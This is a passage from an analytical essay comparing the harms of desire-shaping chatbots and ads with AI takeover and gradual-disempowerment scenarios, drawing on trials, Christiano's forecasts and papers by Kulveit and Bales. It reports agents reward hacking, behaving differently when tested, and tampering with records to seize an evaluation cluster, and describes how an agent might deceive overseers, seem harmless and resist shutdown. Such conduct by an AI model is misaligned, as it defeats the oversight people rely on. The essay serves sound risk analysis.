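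Talking to warm models improved people's mood slightly more than talking to cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health or less loneliness. People who discussed emotional matters had worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a gap too small for most people to notice. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because people who had them for a month were no worse off than people who had a single session, though this last comparison shows only an association.

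The trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose steadily with λ, so some of the attachment may have come from the model agreeing with participants.

### Heavy users

In a similar trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

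Fang and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that people who talked to a chatbot by voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. In the revised version, they detected no significant effects of either the type of chatbot or the topic. People still cite the early result, but it should be given little weight.

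The remaining finding was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse. In the first version's figures, they were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people had been at the start, but some may have used the chatbot more because their month was going badly. Heavy use was also rare. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the trial required, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

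Both trials found that the chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to loneliness. Kirk and colleagues found that it did affect attachment, but Fang and colleagues did not. Kirk and colleagues' British trial was twice as large, and it compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, which may have been a bigger contrast than the one between the two pleasant voices in the other trial.

### What people ask of Claude

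Trial volunteers who talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day may never become very dependent on it. To find more serious cases, Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. Other copies of Claude classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

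The researchers looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, when a person comes to believe something false, or judges or acts in ways that do not fit their own values. They mostly measured the potential for this. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, typically because Claude agreed with a suspicion or grand idea the user already had. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment.

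Some users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, then returned to express regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me". The classifiers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Such cases were rare, but they are close to what Frankfurt's test is meant to identify, because the people themselves rejected what they had done.

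The true rate could be much higher. Someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude, and most people whose beliefs had become distorted still held them. The rates are also measured per conversation, not per person. About 40% of the conversations concerned software, so the rate could be much higher among people who use Claude for company. However, the classifiers may have produced false positives, which would inflate the rates. Over 95% of their ratings were reportedly within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

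Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. This is an association, and people may rate more often, or more kindly, when they talk about their feelings. But Cheng and colleagues found the same preference when they assigned the flattering chatbot at random, so training on immediate approval probably does push chatbots towards replies that leave people worse off.

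### Advertisements and companions for sale

A user who talks to a chatbot all evening on a free plan without advertisements uses the company's computing power and brings in no revenue. Advertising changes this because a longer conversation has room for more advertisements. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort, according to 24 Chasa's *Пускат реклами в ChatGPT, 95% от потребителите не носят приходи*. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026.

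ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that is less than a dollar per user per year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far and a total of 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counts 83 countries and reports only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

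The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI set out rules for advertisements before launching them. They would appear below the answer, clearly labelled, and would not influence what it said. Users under 18 and anyone discussing health, mental health or politics would not see them. People on the free plan can refuse advertisements if they accept a lower daily message limit, according to Babel's *OpenAI почала тестувати рекламу в ChatGPT. Як це працюватиме*. OpenAI also says it does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. In October it added a larger format with pictures of products. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows this format on the screen while ChatGPT generates an image.

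If OpenAI keeps to these rules, many of the advertisements will reach people who already want something, such as groceries for a recipe they have just asked about. That is closer to Stigler's informative advertising than to Galbraith's creation of wants. But OpenAI would still have an incentive to prolong conversations, and the ban on sensitive topics does not obviously cover a lonely man who chats about football every night.

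Companion services depend more directly on the demand for company. The best known is Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. According to figures cited by Fang and colleagues, it handled 20,000 queries a second, and people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues write that Character.AI and rivals such as Replika have attracted hundreds of millions of users, and that the deaths of some young chatbot users have led to lawsuits. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

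People who grow attached to a chatbot companion are in a weak position, because the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users who were distressed when a service went down or changed. If the company sold the service, someone who had confided in a character for two years might have no say over who owned the record of those conversations.

### Relief from loneliness

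Many people say that chatbots help them. Kirk and colleagues cite studies in which users reported better moods, less loneliness and even fewer suicidal thoughts. Trials of chatbots designed to relieve distress have often found modest improvements. Those chatbots differ from general-purpose ones that people use for comfort, but users' reports still deserve weight. A chatbot may be the only company available to someone who has nobody to call at three in the morning.

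The two month-long trials provide little evidence about this benefit, because neither randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot for the whole period. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also saw slightly less of other people, but either change could have come from the season. In the British trial, warm models relieved loneliness no better than cold ones, but both might have relieved it a little. Most participants were also not especially isolated, so a real benefit to the few who were might not show up in the average.

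Dependence on a chatbot is harmful if the chatbot takes time from people who would have been better company, or if losing it leaves the user worse off than before they started using it. Dependence alone need not be harmful, since people also depend on their friends and miss them when they leave. The increased demand that Kirk and colleagues measured would be welcome if the chatbot helped the user. It is harder to defend if, as in their trial, a warmer manner increases demand with no detectable benefit to the user's health.

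People needed company long before chatbots existed, so a chatbot that meets this need has not manufactured it. Ellul described a different way of manufacturing a need at Butlin's, where the same system caused the problem and supplied the remedy. Chatbots would fit that description only if they also made people lonelier. The heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial were lonelier, but that may be why they used the chatbot so much.

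## Desire-shaping and autonomous agents compared, 2019–2026

Someone who grows too fond of a chatbot can still stop using it. Many AI researchers worry more about systems that would find ways to prevent people from turning them off. Heystee (2023) replies in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* that technology is already out of control, and that people overlook this because technology absorbs their aims instead of opposing them.

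### Out of control without being rogue

Heystee calls something out of control if it behaves in a way that is "counter to human interests and/or purposes" and nobody can see how to make it serve them again. He argues, following Ellul, that modern technique fits this definition. Earlier societies used techniques for a few limited purposes within a way of life that had other aims, whereas modern societies pursue efficiency in everything and people adjust their aims to suit.

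He does not call technique "rogue", a word that AI safety organisations use for a system that escapes its makers' control. A rogue AI would work against people and frustrate them, whereas he thinks most people contribute to technique willingly, because schools and workplaces teach them to want what suits it. Those who choose an inefficient life end up on the margins, where they have little effect on anyone else's efficiency.

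Heystee finds three errors in the warnings of Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit:

1. They look for a particular machine that people could confine or switch off, although the drive for efficiency runs through the whole of society and has no switch.
2. They assume that people can still steer AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers.
3. They place the loss of control in the future, which implies that people are in control now.

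The first is hardly an error, since Bostrom was writing about machines, and addressing one risk does not make a writer wrong about another.

The second is a real disagreement about how technology develops. Heystee repeats Ellul's claim that people could not have had nuclear power without the bomb, because the technical problems of the bomb came first. But the first reactor ran in 1942, before anyone had built a bomb, although the bomb project paid for it. Canada and Japan later built nuclear power stations without building bombs. People can therefore sometimes adopt one technique without a related one, more than Heystee allows. It is much less clear that they could stop a technology that several rival states want.

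The third error depends on whether "out of control" means the same thing in both cases. An AI that seized power would prevent people from getting what they knew they wanted. With technique, the problem is that nobody directs the whole. Nobody directs the English language either, and it changes whether or not people approve, but few would call it out of control, because it does not work against their interests. Heystee therefore has to show that technique does, which is difficult if technique has absorbed people's aims and now serves those aims. He needs a standard of human interests that does not depend on what people now want, and like Marcuse he does not supply a usable one.

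Heystee also concedes that if enough individuals took a stand, they might change society's direction. After a successful AI takeover, changing people's minds would no longer be enough. He accepts that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety seem to have a reasonable case that a rogue AI would threaten humanity's existence, and he defers to their expertise on how likely that is. His remaining complaint is that warnings about the future may convince people that they are in control today. That could well be true, but this complaint is about attention and does not make the future danger any smaller.

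### Why agents could be the graver danger

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's approval and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures he gave in Toronto in November, he says the risk that AI will take over within three years is high. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the president of the United States, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

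Agents could adapt to countermeasures, and a capable one might foresee a plan to shut it down and work against it. A town built for cars cannot respond this way to a proposed tram line, though its car dealers may object. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that such a system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and spread confusion so that the public could not tell whether AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing its powers.

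They could also act faster than institutions respond. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) summarises Christiano's forecast that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. The threat that Butler's professor described developed more slowly, and his compatriots had time to fight a civil war over steam engines.

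The loss could also be permanent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano's earlier warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Marcuse's consumers or their children could change their minds, but after a takeover, a change of mind might have no effect.

Christiano says that nobody has a quantitative model of this risk and that any number is a personal opinion. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI the fastest and easiest way. He does not expect them to do that, so he hopes the chance will be much lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives a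 higher figure, a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers could have AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That figure is for capability, and an AI that could overthrow a government might not try.

There is no record of past takeovers to check such forecasts against. Infobae cites the technology site Gizmodo as noting that some AI safety organisations raise funds and that urgency helps them, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. According to Semafor, Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe. His change of mind is therefore more informative than another warning from a lifelong pessimist, but it is still one expert's judgement.

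### Agents that cheat

Most of the evidence about today's agents concerns cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and they disavowed such tricks when asked about them.

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the other results:

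| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that it cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test, and that the next most honest model cheated 39% of the time. A researcher who worked on CheatBench said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. An agent determined to escape human control would presumably be harder to discourage.

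Cheating by an agent supports one step of the argument that agents with a wide range of goals would have reasons to resist people. That step is that the agent's goal differs from what people want, and an agent that knowingly games its score shows such a difference. This does not show that the agent has any aim that outlasts the task, cares whether anyone switches it off, or could win a conflict.

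However, the cheating might lead to worse behaviour. A forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, reports that models trained on fairly harmless cheating also became more likely to cheat when this meant doing serious harm and evading oversight. The post describes this as "some evidence" and acknowledges that the models may have detected that they were being tested.

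An incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, comes closer to a takeover. OpenAI was testing agents on computer security, and the agents tampered with records and took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation to get a good score. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, since they are most of what would distinguish a takeover from an ordinary break-in. But the incident shows that agents can carry out a serious intrusion just to get a good test score.

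A low rate of cheating is only partly reassuring. At 0.8%, an agent would still cheat in 8,000 of a million runs. Models can also recognise tests, and Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Training that penalises cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, unless the models with the lowest rates are partly better at hiding it.

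### Christiano's two failures

Seven years before the Toronto lectures, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a slower danger that is much closer to the fear of manufactured desires. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure whether he ended up with the kind of society he wants.

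AI makes trial and error more powerful, so it helps most with goals that people can measure. Companies can raise reported satisfaction without improving people's lives, and police can reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. For a while people notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and profit comes mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

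This first failure can happen without any machine having a secret aim. A small existing example is chatbots that learn to flatter because users reward flattery. Researchers can look for other examples by comparing what users approve of today with how those users are doing months later.

The second failure starts in training, where developers try out a vast number of possible behaviours and keep those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because good results would lead people to rely on it more. If developers trusted systems that seemed harmless, its best way to gain influence would be to seem harmless.

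Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He is hopeful partly because training changes a system gradually, so it might already be doing roughly what people want before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

The first failure prepares the way for the second. At first, influence-seeking systems would gain influence by being useful, for instance by earning money for their owners or trying to make people happy. People would rely on them for more and more. Once nobody could manage without automated systems, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause many of them to fail at once. The influence-seeking systems would then no longer gain anything by behaving well. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand this unless they had already chosen to depend less on machines, which might itself require great sacrifices.

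One commenter objected that posts like this one mislead readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. If armies are automated by then, whoever or whatever directs them has military power, and people could not fight back even if they united. This is a fair correction, since the slow failure could still end in violence.

### Systems that need people and systems that do not

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI seeks influence. The title refers to a step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

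In their view, these systems serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its output. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too.

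If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Firms and officials who kept people in charge would fall behind those who did not, just as Butler's manufacturers fell behind if they kept their old engines. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say, from a harsher one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

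The main difference between the two dangers is that a system working through desire still needs people. Galbraith's firms need customers, Ellul's factories need workers who can bear the work, and a social media company loses revenue as soon as its users look away. This dependence gives people leverage, because they can strike, cancel or refuse. Commuters in Singapore used that leverage to keep their old fare cards.

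People can fail to use this leverage because manufactured desires make them unwilling to, or because they cannot act together, as with students who stay on TikTok because everyone else does. The leverage still exists, though, and a later generation could use it. Capable agents might remove it altogether, even from people determined to resist, because a strike achieves nothing if the employer does not need the strikers.

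A system that did not need people would also have little reason to shape their desires. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the Controllers teach babies to dislike nature so that they will grow up to buy sports equipment. These lessons would be pointless if machines made the equipment and nobody had to buy it. The fear that technology manufactures desires assumes that manufacturing them is worthwhile, so it could become less relevant as the fear of autonomous agents becomes more relevant. The exception is the period when people can still switch the agents off, because their goodwill would still be useful.

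An invented example shows why firms might keep replacing workers even after they begin to run out of customers. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay $10 million in wages, and workers spend it all, divided evenly among the firms. Replacing a firm's workers with AI costs $4 million.

| Change for one firm | If only this firm replaces its workers | If every firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +$10 million | +$10 million |
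| Cost of AI | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| Sales lost because workers have no wages | −$0.01 million | −$10 million |
| Total | +$5.99 million | −$4 million |

Each firm gains by replacing its workers whatever the others do, so all of them may do it and end up worse off because the replaced workers spend less. The firms would avoid this loss if others bought the goods instead, such as the owners of AI companies or other automated firms. The economy could then carry on without workers' spending, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

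The weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the claim that people who lose their work will also lose their power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have considerable political influence because they vote. Norway's government has a large income from oil and still answers to its citizens. People could also own shares in the AI companies, or tax them and divide the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well in this way for some time, but they expect firms to use their growing wealth to influence the state. The existing examples cannot settle the question, because pensioners have children who work and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army.

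People's leverage also depends on how hard they are to replace, and labour's share of income does not measure this. If AI did 95% of all work but only human engineers could repair the power lines, a strike by those engineers would stop almost everything. Human influence might therefore last much longer than wages do, then disappear quickly once machines could do the last few essential jobs.

AI agents still fail at most of the paid freelance projects they are tested on, but they are improving fast. The Center for AI Safety gives agents these projects and checks whether the results are acceptable. According to IT Brew, the best agent managed 2.5% of them a year ago, and top models now manage about a fifth. Infobae reports that Christiano put the figure at around 40% in November, which probably reflects a newer model.

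### Power over people and power to do things

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks under what conditions people would lose power as AI systems gain it. He distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things, and so do the patients. AI systems could therefore gain a great deal of power to do things without people losing any.

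Bales describes three ways people could lose power. They are dominated if AI systems have illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach's power over his players, by contrast, is legitimate because they consent to it. People are incapacitated if they can no longer get food, form friendships or build a decent life. They are disenfranchised if humanity has no say in the direction of civilisation. This could happen to people who were otherwise comfortable, for example if they kept most of the Earth's resources while AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy.

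The argument that AI would dominate people works only for systems of middling ability. A weak system could not overpower people, and a very strong one might not try, because it would gain little from their labour and face little threat from them. Bales calls the range between these the "Goldilocks zone". Even within it, trade might serve a system better than force, because people would fight back and might have help from other AI systems.

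A very powerful system could still incapacitate people by using up the land, energy and materials they need, even if its goal had nothing to do with their behaviour. This would require what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal, one that covers large scales and long periods and for which more resources are always useful. A program that only has to advise on a share purchase within the next minute does not need resources on that scale.

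Bales's analysis helps answer both fears. He shows that the extreme form of takeover requires several strong assumptions about agents' goals and abilities, and he considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He wrote in 2024, before the incidents that alarmed Christiano, but those incidents mainly concern whether agents pursue goals against their users' wishes. They provide little evidence that agents have goals of unlimited scope.

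Bales mentions that an AI could influence civilisation indirectly by changing what people prefer and believe. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, because people would still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar problems. If a feed changed which issues voters cared about, they would keep their votes, but whoever controlled the feed would gain some power over how they used them.

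### How the dangers combine

An agent that people could still shut down would have a good reason to influence their desires. In Christiano's scenario, an AI depends on persuasion to recruit human allies, and their attachment to it would help. In the British chatbot trial, people who talked to warmer models were sadder when the week's conversations ended, although those models were not pursuing any such goal. Gray Swan tests models for both cheating and manipulation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and scored 30.7% on the test for "dark patterns", which are manipulative ways of steering users. The percentages measure different things, but the same system can evidently have both faults.

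Dependence matters even if the agent persuades nobody. Suppose that people suspect that the AI system running a city's hospitals, traffic and payments has begun to pursue a goal of its own. Let *q* be the chance that they are right, *H* the harm it will do if they are right and leave it on, and *S* the cost of switching it off. Switching it off is worthwhile if

*qH* > *S*, or *q* > *S*/*H*.

Suppose the harm would be $2 billion. If the city has kept its counters open and its staff trained, so that a shutdown costs $1 million, people should act once they think the chance of harm is 0.05%. If it has closed the counters and let the staff go, a shutdown might cost $500 million, and they should wait until the chance reaches 25%. By then the system may have had months to prepare. Reasonable people in the second case would tolerate 500 times as much risk because acting would cost them so much more,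 not because they had become more gullible or fonder of machines.

A capable agent could change both sides of this inequality by reassuring people, which lowers their estimate of *q*, and by making itself more useful, which raises *S*. A harmless system that people like and rely on does the same, so this behaviour would not distinguish a dangerous system from a harmless one.

Rivalry also makes stopping harder. BetaKit reports Christiano's point that not using AI carries its own risks when other people, companies and countries are using it. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he adds that if a laboratory delayed releasing a powerful system for safety reasons, someone might well steal it or the methods for building it. Neither problem comes from manufactured desire, since even a government that didn't like AI could be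 afraid to give it up.

### The dangers side by side

The table compares the clearest case of each danger, with gradual disempowerment between them because it has features of both.

| | Systems that shape desire | Gradual disempowerment | Takeover by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Firms, officials and users, each for their own reasons | The same people, who hand more and more decisions to AI | AI systems with goals that people did not intend |
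| Need for human cooperation | High: people must keep working, buying or watching | Falls as AI replaces them | High at first, then perhaps none |
| Speed | Weeks for a feed, decades for a town built around cars | Probably years or decades | Possibly very fast once agents are capable enough |
| Reversibility | Possible but often costly | Harder the longer it continues | Perhaps impossible |
| Present evidence | Experiments on real people, with mostly modest effects | Rapid automation of some tasks, but no measured loss of human influence overall | Cheating and a serious intrusion during tests, but no attempted takeover |
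| Worst outcome | Lives spent on wants that people would reject on reflection | People without influence, and possibly without necessities | The death of most people, or permanent loss of self-government |
| Remedy | Keep alternatives open, restrict manipulative design, help people to leave together | Protect people's income, ownership and votes | Better training, monitoring and security, and slower development |

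The row on evidence gives a reason to take desire-shaping seriously, while the rows on reversibility and worst outcomes give reasons to prioritise agents. The comparison depends heavily on the chance of a takeover, as a rough calculation shows. If apps waste ten minutes a day for a billion people, they waste about 21 million years of life over three years. If a takeover killed half of the world's eight billion people, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, 160 billion years would be lost. The expected losses are equal if the chance of a takeover within three years is about 1 in 7,700.

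Christiano's September estimate of 15% is more than a thousand times higher than this. Even someone who thinks he is wildly pessimistic could conclude that agents are the greater danger. On these figures, only someone confident that a takeover in this period is almost impossible could conclude the opposite. Bales doubts the existing arguments but does not claim this, saying only that the matter is unsettled.

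The ten minutes and the death toll are guesses, and the calculation counts a wasted minute as being as bad as a minute of life lost, which exaggerates the harm done by apps. But it leaves out any effect of feeds and chatbots on politics or friendship. It also leaves out the value of personal autonomy, the main concern of Marcuse and Ellul. A reader who thinks a contented but managed life is nearly worthless would need a much larger figure in the first column.

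The remedies overlap less than the dangers do. A ban on endless scrolling would not hinder an agent breaking into a computer network, and better security at AI laboratories would not help Nora put down her phone. Keeping alternatives in working order would help with both problems. A hospital that can still draw up its rota by hand gives its staff a way to refuse a bad program, and can switch off a suspect one with much less disruption. But somebody has to pay for equipment and skills that are seldom used, and competitors who do without them will look more efficient.
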